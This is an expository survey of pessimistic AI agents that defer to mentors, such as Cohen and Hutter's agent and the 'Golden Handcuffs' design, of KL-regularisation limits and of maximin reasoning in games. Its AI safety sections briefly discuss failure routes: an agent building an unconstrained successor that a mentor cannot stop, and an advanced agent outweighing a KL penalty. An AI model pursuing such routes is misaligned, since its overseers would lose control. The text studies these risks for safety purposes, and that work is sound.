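The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. This limit matters in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, where a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, so the mentor averages ¾. For any value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, by a margin that does not vanish. This is good for performance, since the agent has noticed a difference in reward that the mentor ignores. But an observer who watches for long enough will become 99% certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin, an event that would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

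The observer becoming certain is a simple event, so the safety theorem applies to it. For β close enough to 1, the agent will probably not make the choice that makes the observer certain. But the event is bound to happen, so the mentor most likely makes that choice, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to certainty. A catastrophe could happen in the same way. A mentor who would never have approached the danger alone may take over when it is one step away, and take that step without recognising the danger.

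In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen replies that taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ with some given probability is also an event, so the theorem covers it too (michaelcohen, 2020). However, predicting a catastrophe generally takes far more computation than recognising one that has just occurred, and the agent's models may not be capable of it.

### Can an agent be too pessimistic to be useful?

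Cohen and Hutter report that in 2003 Gaskett tested agents that plan for an action's worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid this extreme because it leaves out the least likely models, but getting the safety theorem's guarantee means moving β back towards 1. In his post, michaelcohen admits that he does not know how useful the agent would be at a trustworthy level of pessimism. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that any method with no knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

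Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would be useful because people often miss patterns in what they observe. An agent with β at 0.99 can act on any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real, and they suspect, with some hesitation, that people overlook a great many of these. An agent with vast amounts of data and computing power could plausibly find them. But a pattern that nobody has acted on may require an action that nobody has taken, and $\mu_E$ is an obstacle to such actions.

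Cohen returned to the drawbacks of pessimism in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which also outlines a version that engineers might be able to build. A second learner, the adversary, trains a world-model that must fit the data almost as well as the best available model but otherwise gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent trains inside that model. Suppose the training data contain many lies that were all punished. The most likely explanation may be that people punish the lies they detect. The adversary can instead choose a model in which every lie is punished, detected or not, and an agent trained in it learns not to lie. This works only if the harsher model fits the data nearly as well and is not much more complicated. Cohen gives an argument for the design but no experiments.

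Cohen applies the same idea to the problem of finding out what an AI system knows. Suppose the system guards a diamond, and several reporting programs agree with the human labels in the training data. Some may report what the system knows, while others report what a person watching video of the diamond would believe. A thief could fool that person, so Cohen would raise the alarm if any program reports the diamond missing. Like the reward-model ensembles of 2023, this method fails if all the programs make the same mistake.

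Cohen argues that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, this would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic ..." His argument is strong where a mentor is ready to take over or where inaction is harmless, because the designers can see that the agent is useless and then collect more data or lower β. It is weaker for a system that must act within a second, such as a car in traffic, because stopping can cause a crash. Cohen also suggests making the agent pessimistic about only certain questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, so that pessimism hampers it less.

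### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious but maximises ordinary expected value. Every reward it receives lies between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Its pessimistic prior thus has the same effect as a worst-case rule, as in Wald's result.

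The agent builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. At each step the agent calculates the highest value it can expect. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. To learn from its mentor or mentors, the agent also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. The mentor then stays in control for a period that slowly lengthens over time. At all other steps the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

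The threshold of −1 is easier to reach than it looks. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ that every reward from now on will be $-L$. Otherwise the best it can hope for is 1 at every step, so its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) \;=\; 1-(L+1)\,p.$$

This is −1 or lower when $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. A 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor when $L = 99$, and a 0.2% chance is enough when $L = 999$.

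In a new situation, this probability comes from models much like $\mu_E$. For any short program that reads the history and halts when an event occurs, AIXI's collection includes an environment that runs normally until the program halts and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. That environment has more weight if the program is shorter. The imagined risk is therefore high right after an event that a short program can detect, and the mentor takes over. The agent also foresees this drop in value, so it avoids actions that would cause it.

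Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is the same constant for all events, the agent never causes $E$ by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds only with high probability and weakens as the true environment becomes more complex, whereas this one is certain and does not depend on the environment's complexity. The price is that every extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an $L$ about a million times larger. The theorem covers repetitions too, and a large $L$ can keep the agent from causing $E$ even after mentors have done so several times.

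### How quickly does it catch up?

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on how often the agent trails the best mentor by ε or more, not counting mentors it almost never consults. For any positive ε, the expected number of such steps among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+ε}$. Ignoring constants and the ε in the exponent, that is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. Cohen and Hutter gave no rate.

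The constants are large, though. The proof bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can never exceed $T$. With $L = 99$, one term of this bound is $60{,}000\,T^{2/3}$, which is larger than $T$ until $T$ passes $2\times10^{14}$. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The $T^{2/3}$ term also grows with the square of $L$, so extra safety weakens the performance guarantee.

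The mentors also stay busy for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, the theorem's schedule leaves a mentor in control for about 70% of the steps around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion. These figures include only the random handovers. If the real rewards are never negative, the safety override adds only a limited number of steps on average over the agent's whole lifetime. A practical version would need a faster schedule and a new proof.

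### What Ebtekar and Cohen concede

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. Restricting the models to those that run within a time limit, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes an agent computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, can approximate the design. They have not tested this, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether any value of $L$ gives enough safety and performance for real tasks.

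The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. If a short program can recognise an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent will avoid that outcome just as it avoids a catastrophe. Such outcomes could include a cure for a disease or a first deal with a new trading partner. More adventurous mentors would widen the range of what the agent may do, but only if someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

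The theorem doesn't cover events that the mentors cause, so the agent's safety depends on them. Each mentor also has to act in situations that other policies have created, as in the coin-flipping example. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as a problem for further study.

The last difficulty is that the agent might build a successor without its constraints. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule out the agent being the first to build such a successor only if a program short enough for the chosen $L$ could recognise one.

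### Asking for help by other rules

An agent can decide when to ask its mentor without computing a worst-case value. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor, whom she calls the advisor. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If even one of them implies that the mentor would never take the action, the agent delegates to the mentor. It therefore uses a worst-case test for safety and an ordinary sampling method to pursue reward.

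Kosoy assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally. The agent then approaches the best possible performance, which may be far better than the advisor's. The bound on its average regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is closer to 1 the further ahead the agent looks. Looking 10,000 times further ahead cuts the bound by a factor of ten. The result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in this respect, but it covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

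Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, without assigning probabilities to world-models. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate for ever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They also prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the total added risk and the rate of asking can both tend to zero as the time horizon grows.

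To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent first predicts what the mentor would do. If it has already seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar situation, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks. This rule assumes that an action that was safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the measure of similarity has to reflect that.

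Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, both the regret against the mentor and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, a million steps lead to about 32,000 questions when $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the agent would ask at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity. They suggest a record of earlier behaviour could greatly reduce the number of questions.

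### Staying close to what a human would do

Language-model developers commonly restrain a system by penalising it for departing from a trusted base policy, a method called KL regularisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines this method. If the base policy takes an action with probability $p$, a system that makes the action certain incurs a penalty of $\ln(1/p)$. The penalty is infinite for an action that the trusted human would never take, because $p = 0$.

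In practice, the base policy is a model that predicts human behaviour. A good Bayesian predictor remains uncertain about what a human would do in unfamiliar situations, and might give the same action a probability of 1%. The penalty is then only 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Cohen and colleagues prove that the restraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when its base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could plausibly arise in practice, though current systems were too weak to show the exact failure.

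"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the new principle, doubt about whether the human would take an action counts against that action, so the agent is pessimistic about the human's policy instead of the world. Cohen and Hutter's agent follows the older principle in the limit. As β approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action its mentor would never take falls to zero, provided that its models can recognise such actions.

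## What does an agent lose by treating its partner as an adversary?

Unlike a mentor, who is there to help the agent, a partner has its own interests. A maximin agent plans as if those interests were the exact opposite of its own. In some games, this makes both players miss out on most of what they could have earned together. In others, it does no harm or even helps.

### The stag hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove

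In the stag hunt, two maximin players get 3 each instead of 5. Pessimism causes this loss, because either player would hunt the stag if it trusted an estimate that the other was likely enough to do the same.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The worst case is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so two maximin players defect and get 1 each. Pessimism does not cause this bad result, because defecting gives a player one more point whatever its partner does. Even a player who was certain that its partner would cooperate would defect, to get 4 instead of 3.

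In Hawk-Dove, each player chooses either to fight (hawk) or to give way (dove). Two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. The worst case is −1 for hawk and 0 for dove, so a pessimist using maximin chooses dove, and two pessimists get 1 each. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses hawk half the time. Both then get only 0.5 on average, because a quarter of their meetings end in a fight.

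| Game | Maximin choice | Two maximin players get | Nash equilibria | Best equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hare | 3 each | 5 each or 3 each | 5 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 1 each | 1 each | 3 each |
| Hawk-Dove | Dove | 1 each | 2 and 0, or 0.5 each | 1 each |

Pessimists do well in Hawk-Dove only when they meet each other. A maximin player plays dove, and the best reply to dove is hawk, so a partner that knows it faces one can take 2 and leave the pessimist with 0, its security level.

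Maximin can also do badly when the players' interests coincide completely. In a coordination game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven include in their survey of classic two-by-two games, both players get 4 if they both choose the first option, 2 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. An adversary would try to mismatch, so a maximin player must randomize, choosing the first option with probability one third. Two players who do this choose differently four times in nine and average 1.33 each, less than the 2 they would each get if both always chose the second option.

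### Learning to play against a foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, made the choice between trust and suspicion part of a learning algorithm. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Littman's agent keeps a separate estimate for every combination of its own action $a$ and the other player's action $o$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new state $s'$, it makes the update

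$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The two versions of the algorithm differ in the value $V$ they give to a state:

$$V_{\text{foe}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o),\qquad V_{\text{friend}}(s)=\max_{a,\,o}\,Q(s,a,o).$$

A foe-learner assumes that the other player will do whatever is worst for the learner, and it picks the probabilities $\pi(a)$ of its own actions accordingly. A friend-learner assumes that the other player will do whatever is best for the learner. If the stag hunt is the only state and the hunters meet once, the foe value is 3 and the friend value is 5.

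The foe rule is the same as in minimax-Q, which Littman introduced for zero-sum games in 1994. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its estimates converge to the true worst-case values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and every combination of state and actions keeps occurring. Once the estimates are right, the strategy earns at least the security level on average against any partner. Until then, the guarantee can fail because a strategy that is maximin for the learned estimates may not be maximin for the real game (*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, 2014).

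The friend rule also has a guarantee, but only in games without conflict. According to *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), friend-learners in a one-shot game of this kind are certain to reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone, as long as there is only one such equilibrium. If two equilibria tie for best, the learners may aim for different ones.

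To get its guarantee, a foe-learner gives up reward it could have earned with a partner that is not a foe. Its table contains estimates of what happens when the partner hunts stag and when the partner hunts hare, but not of how often the partner does each. According to the survey, minimax-Q keeps to its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. It is just as unresponsive to partners it could work with.

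Pessimism about a later state also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to it. Suppose an agent can earn 3.5 alone now or spend a step walking to a stag hunt. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the hunt is worth 4.5 to an agent that expects to share a stag but only 2.7 to a foe-learner. The foe-learner therefore takes the 3.5 and never reaches the hunt.

### Five grid games

In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) compared both attitudes with two ways of finding better joint plans. They designed five games in which two players move around a small grid. A player gains 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each move (10 in the last game), and loses nothing for standing still. A round ends when either player reaches a goal, so both can score only by arriving at the same time. Each step also has a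 5% chance of ending the round.

In each test, both players used the same method. Security players planned against the worst possible opponent, as a foe-learner does, while friend players each assumed the other would help. The third method looked for a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that neither player gains by disobeying and that may link the players' random choices. The fourth, the paper's own algorithm, FolkEgal, looked for the joint plan that gives the less fortunate player the largest gain over its security level. Because the players meet over many rounds, each can enforce the plan by threatening to hold the other to its security level if it deviates. The table shows the average payoff per player, with two numbers where the players' payoffs differ.

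| Game | Security | Friend | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 45.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 88.3 and 43.7 | 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0 | −20 | 68.2 and 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −200 | 32.1 and 42.1 | 37.2 |

The zeros come from players who never move. In the coordination game, the two players only have to pass each other without colliding. But a hostile opponent could always block the way to the goal, and each step would then incur a penalty for nothing, so both security players stand still. In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Each security player assumes the other won't, so neither moves.

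Naive trust did even worse in four of the five games. In the compromise game, each friend player expects the other to make way, so the two push against each other until the round ends, after 20 steps on average. The penalty of 1 per step brings their average score to −20, and the asymmetric game's penalty of 10 per step brings it to −200. The friend players beat the security players only in the coordination game, where they still sometimes collided and averaged little more than half the score of players with a joint plan.

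The grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that players can miss the gains from cooperation without being pessimistic. Each player can race for a shared goal in the centre, with a 50% chance of getting there first, or walk a little further to a private goal that it is sure to reach. Racing is better whatever the other player does. The security players raced and scored 46.5, the same as the players in the correlated equilibrium, who were not pessimistic. FolkEgal scored 88.8 by having one player wait beside the shared goal until the other reached its private one, with the two taking turns between rounds.

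These scores show what two players can gain from a shared plan, but not how one player should treat a stranger, because every method was given the rules and payoffs in advance and was always paired with a copy of itself. The games were also designed to bring out differences between the methods, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how large they would be elsewhere.

### A partner who may be honest

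Pessimism can lead an agent to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma if its choice today affects how others behave tomorrow. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a population in which each agent plays twice, first when young against an old agent, then when old against a young one. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets a stigma that its next partner can see.

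A share $\pi$ of the agents are honest. They cooperate with anyone who has a clear record and defect against anyone with a stigma. The rest are strategic. A strategic agent gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and $b > 1$ if it defects against a cooperator. If it cooperates with a defector, it suffers a private loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. Strategic old agents always defect because they won't play again. A strategic young agent who meets an old one with a clear record therefore has to weigh the chance that this partner is honest.

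Suppose that 60% of agents are honest, $b$ is 1.5, and the young agent's $\ell$ is 0.5. In the only equilibrium of the kind Li and Lukyanov study, all strategic young agents cooperate with partners who have clear records, so every record stays clear and a clear record is no evidence of honesty. Cooperating then brings 1 with 60% probability and −0.5 with 40%, an average of 0.4. It also preserves a clear record, worth 1.5 in old age, for a total of 1.9. Defecting brings a total of 1.5 whether the partner is honest (1.5 now and nothing later) or not (nothing now and 1.5 later), so an agent that goes by expected value cooperates.

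The worst-case reasoner compares the same two actions but assumes a dishonest partner. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 1.5, so it defects. Li and Lukyanov prove that this happens for every positive $\ell$ and every share of honest agents, even 99%, because in the worst case cooperating is always worth exactly $\ell$ less than defecting.

If all strategic agents reason this way, they all end up poorer. With the numbers above, they earn an average of 1.26 over their lives, because 60% of them exploit an honest partner when young and carry a stigma into old age. When everyone went by expected value, the agent with $\ell = 0.5$ earned 1.9. The difference depends on enough agents being honest. If no more than a third of the population is honest and $b$ is still 1.5, strategic agents who go by expected value also defect.

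### Games in which caution costs nothing

All the losses so far come from comparing maximin with a better plan. The usual standard in game theory is Nash equilibrium, and maximin sometimes does about as well as that. In 1964 the economist John Harsanyi discussed the following game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
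| Row plays x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

The game's only equilibrium is mixed and gives the row player 1.5 and the column player 1.6, which are also their security levels. Each player can therefore guarantee its equilibrium payoff by playing maximin, but not by playing its equilibrium strategy. The row player's equilibrium strategy earns only 0.4 if the column player chooses y.

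Harsanyi called such games unprofitable and argued that maximin is the rational choice in them. Robert Aumann, another game theorist, also found it hard to see why anyone would play the equilibrium strategies. In 2002 experiments on these games, some results favoured maximin and others favoured equilibrium.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether maximin can do strictly better. They were responding to an old argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman that agents who do not maximise their payoffs lose out to those who do. If so, people who treat every dealing as zero-sum should gradually disappear. Hargreaves Heap and Seven's main counterexample is a symmetric game with three actions. The table shows a player's own payoff.

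| Own action | Partner plays x | Partner plays y | Partner plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and both get 5.75 on average. The maximin strategy is to choose y five eighths of the time and z three eighths, which guarantees an average of at least 5.5. When two maximin players meet, they average 6.125 each.

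Maximin players do better because their caution rules out x, the action that does the most damage. Two players who both choose y get 8 each. If one of them chooses x instead, that player gets 9 and the other gets 4. But x earns nothing against z, so a maximin player avoids it. As a result, two maximin players both choose y in 39% of their meetings, compared with 6% in equilibrium.

Maximin also does well in a mixed population. Against an equilibrium player it earns 5.75, the same as another equilibrium player would, while the equilibrium player earns only 5.625. A few maximin players could therefore spread through a population of equilibrium players, but not the reverse. This answers Alchian and Friedman as long as these are the only two rules in the population. But a player who always chose y would earn 7.625 in a population of maximin players, more than any of them.

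Even that player would not harm the pessimist, who earns 6.5 against it. In another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games, the best reply to a maximin player earns 7 and gives the maximin player 8. Being predictable therefore lowers the pessimist's payoff in Hawk-Dove, but not in every game.

### How common are such games?

A single example could depend on carefully chosen numbers, so Hargreaves Heap and Seven looked for a general method of producing such examples. Suppose each player receives a bonus or penalty that depends only on what the other player does. No player can influence its own bonus or penalty, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same. But the bonuses and penalties change which outcomes are worst, and therefore change the maximin strategies.

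If we subtract 4 from a player's payoff in the game above when the partner plays x, and add 3 when the partner plays y or z, the equilibrium strategies stay the same and now earn 5.25. Maximin now chooses z, and two maximin players get 6 each. If we then add 1 when the partner plays y and subtract 1 when the partner plays z, the equilibrium still earns 5.25 and maximin still chooses z, but two maximin players now get 5 each. So we can't tell which rule will earn more from a game's incentives alone.

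They prove that for any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, suitable bonuses raise both players' security levels to their equilibrium payoffs without changing those payoffs. If both players randomise in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions, suitable bonuses can also make two maximin players do better than the equilibrium by any margin.

A further theorem shows that games in which maximin beats every equilibrium for both players are more than a negligible share of all games. If both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, these games fill a positive volume in the space of possible payoffs. The proof starts from a game with two actions for one player and three for the other, where the maximin players get 2.33 each and the only equilibrium gives 1.5 and 2. Small changes to the payoffs preserve this order, so a whole region of games around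 this one has the same property. Adding actions that no one would ever use extends the result to larger games.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in games where each player has two actions, whenever two maximin players both earn more than their security levels, some equilibrium gives at least one of them as much or more. In Hawk-Dove, for example, maximin players both play dove and get 1 each. That is more than either gets in the mixed equilibrium, but in the equilibrium where one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 2. Most textbook examples give each player two actions, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven suggest that this may be why maximin has a poor reputation.

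They compared maximin with equilibrium play in all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which two players have three actions each and rank the nine possible outcomes without ties. They considered only strategies without randomising. Of the 56,000 games with at least one equilibrium of this kind, maximin gives both players a better outcome than every equilibrium in 1.83%, while some equilibrium gives both players a better outcome than maximin in 54.25%. They conclude that neither rule is superior on balance.

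In the 20,160 games with exactly one equilibrium, the equilibrium and maximin rules lead to the same outcome 73% of the time. Equilibrium is better for both players in 23% of the games and maximin in 4%, so equilibrium is better in about six of every seven games where the outcomes differ.

The case for maximin is stronger in games with several equilibria, because the 54.25% figure depends on the players settling on the good one. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, one equilibrium gives the two players 4 and 2, the other gives them 3 and 5, and players who aim for different equilibria get nothing. If all four combinations are equally likely, each player averages 1.75, while maximin would guarantee each of them 2.

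### What the pair could have had

Maximin players can match or beat a Nash equilibrium and still earn much less than they would by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, maximin does as well as the equilibrium, but both players get only a third of what cooperation would have given them. In the game where two maximin players get 6.125 and two equilibrium players get 5.75, two players who could make a binding agreement would both choose y and get 8. Maximin closes only a sixth of the gap between equilibrium and the best the pair could do. In the first version with bonuses, where maximin earns 6 and equilibrium 5.25, both players could have had 11.

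Even in Harsanyi's unprofitable game, players who alternated between the outcomes with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 4) would average 2 and 2.5, well above the 1.5 and 1.6 they get under either rule. The comparison with Nash shows whether a pessimist would gain by switching to another rule for playing alone, but not what the two players could gain by acting together, which FolkEgal measured in the grid games.

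### Expecting little and contributing more

Pessimism can move a pair towards its best outcome or away from it, depending largely on how one player's effort affects the value of the other's. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey study players who lack firm probabilities for what others will do. If each player's contribution benefits the others, a cautious player gives extra weight to the possibility that the others will contribute little. This can raise or lower its own contribution.

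Efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other. Suppose a joint project pays each player 2 for every unit of the smaller contribution, and each unit costs its contributor 1. Each player does best by contributing exactly as much as they expect the other to contribute. Two players who each expect the other to contribute nothing will therefore contribute nothing and earn nothing, although each would have made a profit of 1 if both had contributed one unit. The stag hunt has the same structure.

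Efforts are strategic substitutes if one player's effort makes the other's less necessary. In that case, a player who expects nothing from others does more itself, so Eichberger and Kelsey conclude that ambiguity may reduce free-riding on a public good. Their later paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2006), extends the analysis to players who respond to ambiguity with optimism.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through a case of this kind. Two players protect a shared system, which is safe if either player's measure works. Suppose a safe system is worth 50 to each player, and a measure that works with probability $x$ costs $50x^2$. In equilibrium, each player relies partly on the other, chooses a probability of one third and gets 22.2. A maximin player assumes the other will do nothing and chooses a probability of one half. Two maximin players get 25 each, the highest equal payoff possible.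 But if a safe system is worth 90, each maximin player chooses 0.9, and both bear the cost of a measure when one alone would protect the system nearly as well. They get 48.6 each, against 53.9 in equilibrium.

The effects reverse when one player's effort hurts the other, because the worst case is then too much effort from the other. In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's model of an arms race, two sides each divide 100 units between weapons and production, and their shares of total production depend on their shares of the weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on weapons and ends up with 50. A maximin player assumes its opponent will spend everything on weapons, which would leave so little production to win that it spends only 41 itself. Two such players end up with 59 each. Without any weapons, they would each have 100. Both sides choose once and at the same time, so the model leaves out escalation.

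Two competing firms give a similar result, which depends heavily on the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose the price is 20 minus total output, and each unit costs 8 to make. In equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If neither firm can make more than 6 units, a maximin firm prepares for its rival to make 6, so it makes 3. Two such firms earn 18 each, as much as a cartel that split its profits equally, and their customers pay 14 instead of 12. If each firm could make 10 units, the equilibrium would stay the same, but a maximin firm would prepare for its rival to make 10, so it would make only 1. Two such firms would earn 10 each.

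## Why might a pessimist never learn that its partner would cooperate?

A pessimist could give up its caution if it saw enough good behaviour, because the evidence would shrink its uncertainty set. But an agent that avoids relying on its partner often doesn't see how the partner acts when someone relies on it, so it keeps its pessimistic belief whether or not the belief is true.

Suppose a hunter in the stag hunt observes only its own catch. A hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so the hunter learns nothing about the partner by catching hares. It could learn by trying for the stag a few times, since each attempt would yield 5 or 0 depending on the partner, but a pessimist judges those attempts by their worst case too. If the chance of a willing partner could be as low as 50%, the pessimist assumes that each attempt will yield 2.5 on average, 0.5 less than a hare, and that it will learn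 only that it should have kept hunting hares. An expected-value agent might accept that loss for the chance of discovering a reliable partner, but the pessimist gives that chance no weight.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named and defined this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. They may be wrong about what would happen after a choice nobody makes.

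In one example, hunters from two large groups are paired at random for each hunt, one from each group. In both groups, 90% hunt stag. They succeed nine times in ten, earn 4.5 per hunt on average, and keep hunting stag. The other 10% hunt hare because they think only half of their partners would hunt stag with them. They earn 3 every time, as they expected. Nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium, and the hare hunters keep earning 1.5 less per hunt than they would from hunting stag. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a hare hunter who knew the true share of stag hunters would switch.

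An expected-value hunter gets stuck like this only if it initially puts the chance of a willing partner below 60%, whereas a maximin hunter gets stuck even if every partner hunts stag. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this, that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to unknown probabilities. A player who repeats one strategy eventually learns the odds it faces, but the odds of every untried strategy stay unknown, which makes those strategies less attractive to a player with this aversion.

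In the main example, a player can take a safe payoff of slightly more than 1 or play one of two versions of matching pennies. The low-stakes version pays 1 or 2, and the high-stakes version pays 0 or 4. An expected-value player never takes the safe payoff because, whatever it believes about its opponents, either heads or tails in the high-stakes version has an expected payoff of at least 2. A pessimist that has always taken the safe payoff has never seen an opponent move, so it considers every pattern of play possible. Its worst case is 1 in the low-stakes version and 0 in the high-stakes version, so it keeps taking the safe payoff. The example assumes that players cannot randomise, because tossing a coin in the high-stakes version would guarantee an average of 2. In the stag hunt, randomising would not give the pessimist a guarantee better than the safe payoff.

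The theorem also assumes that players observe their own payoffs. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who suspect that all their models of the others may be wrong. For them, Formenti finds, more aversion to uncertainty doesn't always add equilibria, but better feedback provably shrinks the set. If the hare hunters in the example could see what their partners did, they would discover the 90% and switch.

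Watching the partner isn't always enough, though. If two hunters both go after hares, each correctly observes what the other does but never learns what the other would do if it expected cooperation. To find out, one of them has to act differently first. Economists have long recognised the general problem. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) explains that players who never experiment can hold on to false beliefs about moves outside the usual course of play.

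### People who trust strangers too little

Trust games put people in the hare hunter's position, because the second player makes a decision only if the first player trusts them. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this one-sided feedback explains why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The psychologist Jeremy Dean describes the design in *The Trust Gap*. Each of 120 participants had €7.50 and watched 56 short videos of other people. The participant could keep the money or hand it over. If they handed it over, it grew to €30 and the other person chose whether to give half back. One group learned the other person's decision only when they handed over the money, while another group learned it every time.

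Participants thought that 52% of the people they saw would share the money, when 80% actually would. If 52% share, handing over the money is worth €7.80 on average, hardly more than keeping it. If 80% share, it is worth €12. Participants who always received feedback raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. They were less cynical than participants who received one-sided feedback or none.

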